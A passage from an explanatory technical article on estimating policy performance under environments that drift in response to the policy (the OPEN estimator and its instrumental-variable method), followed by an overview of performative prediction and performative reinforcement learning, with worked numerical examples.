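The published derivation assumes that the noise in the input is uncorrelated with the noise in the value to be predicted. That usually isn't true with the environment correction, because Ĵᵢ and WᵢĴᵢ₊₁ both contain the weight Wᵢ. Including this correlation in the example gives a slope of 0.960, so the published formula exaggerates the bias here. A slope of 0.960 is still far too low for a long forecast, since after 200 episodes it would leave 0.03% of the original performance instead of 20%.

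### Earlier estimates as instruments

OPEN removes the bias with an *instrumental variable*, a tool from econometrics. An instrument is a variable that is correlated with the true input but not with the input's noise. OPEN can use the previous estimate, Ĵᵢ₋₁, as the instrument. It is correlated with Jᵢ because performance usually carries over from one episode to the next, and it is uncorrelated with the noise in Ĵᵢ because importance sampling is unbiased in whatever environment the earlier episodes have produced.

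The regression then has two stages. It predicts Ĵᵢ from Ĵᵢ₋₁, which gives a smoother version of the input, and then it predicts WᵢĴᵢ₊₁ from that smoother input. For the simple rule, the two stages reduce to one formula:

θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁WᵢĴᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁Ĵᵢ

Ordinary regression divides by the sum of Ĵᵢ², where the squared noise terms are all positive. Here each product combines two different episodes, so positive and negative noise cancel over many episodes.

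The instrument has to be strongly related to the input. Otherwise, the denominator can be close to zero by chance, which makes the estimate unstable. Chandak and colleagues found that Ĵᵢ₋₁ was too noisy to work well in practice, so they instead combined the behaviour policy's actual return with a less variable form of importance sampling.

To reduce the noise further, the method applies the importance weights to the squared errors, as Pro-WLS does, instead of to the values being predicted. The first stage weights each squared error by Wᵢ and the second by WᵢWᵢ₊₁.

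### When the estimate converges

Both versions of the estimator converge to the true θ with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows. The theorems require that:

- the fixed rule of change holds
- the importance ratios stay below some limit
- successive estimates are correlated
- both stages of the regression use the correct linear form.

The linear form in the proof has no constant term. Apart from noise, performance can therefore only grow or shrink by a fixed percentage, or stay the same. It can't decline and then level off above zero, as it might if a worn motor eventually stopped getting worse.

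Later episodes must also keep adding information. The proof divides by the average of Ĵᵢ₋₁Ĵᵢ, so that average must not shrink to zero. In the robot example it does shrink to zero, because wear drives all returns towards zero. Later episodes then add almost nothing to either sum in the formula, and the noise from the early episodes never averages out.

The experiments also went beyond the theorem, which covers a rule based on one past episode. Their rule used several hundred past episodes (the paper gives 400 in one place and 300 in another). With 400, the first stage has 800 inputs and only 1,600 episodes to learn from, and the second has 400 inputs and 1,200 episodes. Chandak and colleagues stopped the fitting early to limit overfitting and left the theory for this version to future work.

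### When past performance is not enough

Using more past episodes can make the assumption hold in some cases where it would otherwise fail. Suppose performance follows the wave sin(i). A value of 0.5 could occur on the way up or on the way down, so one value isn't enough to determine the next. The last two values are enough, because the next value is about 1.08 times the latest one minus the one before it. The assumption also allows sudden jumps if past values reveal their pattern.

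Other failures are harder to repair. Chandak and colleagues describe a motor that degrades without affecting performance until it breaks and performance drops to zero. Past performance can't predict the break, no matter how many values are available. Vibration or temperature readings might, but OPEN doesn't use them in its forecast.

Different causes can also produce the same performance. When the robot's return falls from 10 to 9, it may recover tomorrow if the cause is a wet floor, but it won't if the cause is a worn motor. A forecasting rule fitted to both cases would average them and be wrong in each.

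A new policy may also take the environment into conditions that the log doesn't cover. If the motors in the log have lost at most 10% of their strength, it is an extrapolation to assume that they will keep weakening at the same rate beyond that. Safety depends most on this extrapolation when the new policy does more damage than the behaviour policy did.

### Tests with robots, patients and ambulances

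Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated domains:

| Domain | What changes | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Running lowers later returns | Active |
| Car in a valley | The faster it drives in an episode, the more acceleration it loses | Active |
| Type 1 diabetes | The patient's body parameters oscillate | Passive |
| Air ambulances | The rate of urgent calls oscillates, and ambulances get slower with use | Hybrid |

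In the ambulance domain, four aircraft serve 34 zones of a conflict region, and calls have three priority levels. Sending an aircraft to a minor case can leave none for an urgent one.

In each trial, a behaviour policy collected 2,000 episodes, and the methods had to predict the evaluated policy's performance over the next 200. To measure the true performance, Chandak and colleagues copied the environment at the end of the log, ran the evaluated policy in the copies and averaged its performance over 30 possible futures. They ran 30 trials for every method at each speed of drift. The comparison methods were weighted importance sampling on the whole log, the same estimator on the last 400 episodes, and Pro-WLS.

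In an example run with the robot, the behaviour policy mostly walked and the evaluated policy mostly ran. The evaluated policy's performance declined slowly in the logged data and faster after it was deployed. OPEN predicted the faster decline, which extending the past trend would have missed.

The paper reports the other results only in charts of bias and mean squared error. The estimator that used the whole record worked well without drift, but its bias grew as drift became faster. Pro-WLS followed the changes better but was still much less accurate than OPEN under active and hybrid drift. When drift was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its mean squared error was high too.

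OPEN also did better than Pro-WLS under passive drift, for which Pro-WLS was designed, both in the diabetes simulator and in a version of the robot task whose rewards fluctuated independently of the policy. Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to the Fourier curve in Pro-WLS, which was too inflexible with few waves and extrapolated badly with many. They used five waves in all the experiments. Forecasting 200 episodes is hard with such a curve, so the results are weaker evidence about the short forecasts for which SPIN used similar curves.

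The behaviour policies also made importance sampling easier than it might be elsewhere. In three of the domains, the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the evaluated policy and random actions, which keeps each ratio below 2. The weights can still become large. As an illustration, with three actions and 30 decisions per episode, a single episode's weight can reach about 190,000, and OPEN multiplies the weights of two neighbouring episodes.

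### No confidence bound

OPEN gives a single number for each policy, without a confidence interval or a safety test. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". They say users face a difficult choice between OPEN, which allows for drift, and older methods that give confidence intervals but assume a fixed environment.

A safety test would need an interval for a long forecast, where small errors in θ have a large effect. For the policy that runs 80% of the time, θ = 0.992 gives a total return of 959 over 200 days on a new robot. An estimate of 0.995 would give a forecast of 1,215, which is 27% too high. Walking every day would earn 1,600, so the test would reject the candidate in both cases, but the same error could easily lead to the wrong decision if the two policies' returns were closer.

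SPIN's wild bootstrap doesn't directly supply the interval because it requires independent noise, and active drift makes each environment depend on random events in the previous episode. The forecast also feeds each predicted value into the next prediction, so a valid interval must account for how errors in the rule build up. Even a valid interval wouldn't help if the rule itself were wrong, as with the motor that breaks without warning.

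### Stable and optimal predictions

Another line of research is about how to choose a policy when the environment responds to the choice. It began with work on predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction affects its own accuracy.

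They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with settings θ is in use. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data from its own distribution D(θ). This leads to two different goals:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Each model counts on the data that it would itself produce.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

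Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The number ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

In a stable model, the prediction matches the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ and θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results for x = 1 are as follows (illustration):

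| Model | θ | Prediction | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is overconfident, but its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds. Retraining the model on the resulting data would correct its prediction down to 77%. Further retraining would lead to the stable model, which has a higher loss.

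Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and a small change in the model has a sufficiently small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. When the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data can change abruptly, all stable and optimal models are close together.

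The overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) likens stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even if a much better model exists. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

### Policies that shape their own environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to sequences of decisions, where a policy can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A policy is optimal if it has the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it induces. A policy is stable if no other policy would have a higher return in the environment that the stable policy induces.

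Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If a policy picks a with probability θ, then a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ. The average reward per step is therefore

1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ)

The average reward is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, action a then earns 0.45, action b earns 0.55, and the average is 0.525. A learner that treats these rewards as fixed switches to always choosing b, expecting 0.55. The rewards then adjust until both actions earn 0.5, so the learner earns less than the 0.525 it had before but has no reason to change again.

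A safety test in a shared environment wouldn't prevent this. If the mixed policy is the baseline, b looks better before the switch and equally good after it, so the new policy never performs worse than the baseline in the same episode.

Mandal and colleagues show that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on few states and actions. For example, with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both limits on the environment's sensitivity to the policy set at 0.01, their formula requires a penalty weight of about two million. At that weight, rewards would have almost no influence on the policy.

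Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments, where a learner steered through a grid while other agents could override its moves. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining failed to settle when the other agents reacted very sharply to the learner's policy. When they reacted more smoothly, retraining settled only if the penalty was strong enough.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this line of work for pursuing stable but suboptimal policies, and aims for an algorithm that converges to the optimal policy.

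### Environments that respond gradually

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Mandal and colleagues likewise let the environment depend only on the current policy. Neither framework fits the robot, whose returns depend on how often it has run before.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each environment as depending on both the current policy and the previous environment. It assumes that if one policy keeps running, the environment approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the starting environment. It assesses a policy's stability in that limit.

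The robot as described so far violates this assumption, because a robot that only walks keeps whatever wear it already has. It would fit if technicians restored, say, 2% of the lost performance every night. The robot's daily return would then approach 6.7 if it always ran and 8 if it always walked. Walking is optimal in the long run, but running is the only stable policy, since it yields a higher return than walking in any given condition. If a new robot switched from walking to running, its returns would stay above 8 for about a month, so early data would support the wrong decision.

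Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining. The simplest method updates the policy after every round. Delayed retraining keeps each policy running for several rounds so the environment can settle before the next update. Their own method, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining (MDRR), also updates the policy only after several rounds, but it learns from the data from all those rounds instead of only the last.

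Waiting to retrain helps most when the environment adjusts quickly. Five rounds complete 97% of the adjustment if half of what remains happens in each round, but only 41% if a tenth does. Using data from all rounds helps most when the environment adjusts slowly, because neighbouring environments are then similar. As an illustration, when the dependence on the previous environment is 0.9 and each policy is deployed for five rounds, the paper's formula gives a reduction of about 70% in the data needed per round compared with delayed retraining, given a suitable setting. In the paper's simulations, MDRR converged significantly faster than the other two methods.

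Two papers from 2026 drop the requirement that data respond smoothly to the model. Without smoothness, a stable prediction may not exist. Suppose a navigation app predicts the probability p that a road will be jammed. Drivers avoid the road if p is at least 0.5, which leaves it clear, and otherwise they jam it. Retraining then jumps between 0 and 1 forever. But picking 0.49 or 0.50 at random each day is an approximately *stable mixture*, because the road is jammed half the time and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the combined data.

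*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms reaches stability however the data change in response to the deployed models. The algorithm's average loss only has to approach that of the best fixed model on the data that arrived. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to find stable mixtures of models with few changes of model, because deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data. A stable mixture can still perform poorly, since the comparison uses only data that the chosen models produced, which in the robot example would come from worn motors.
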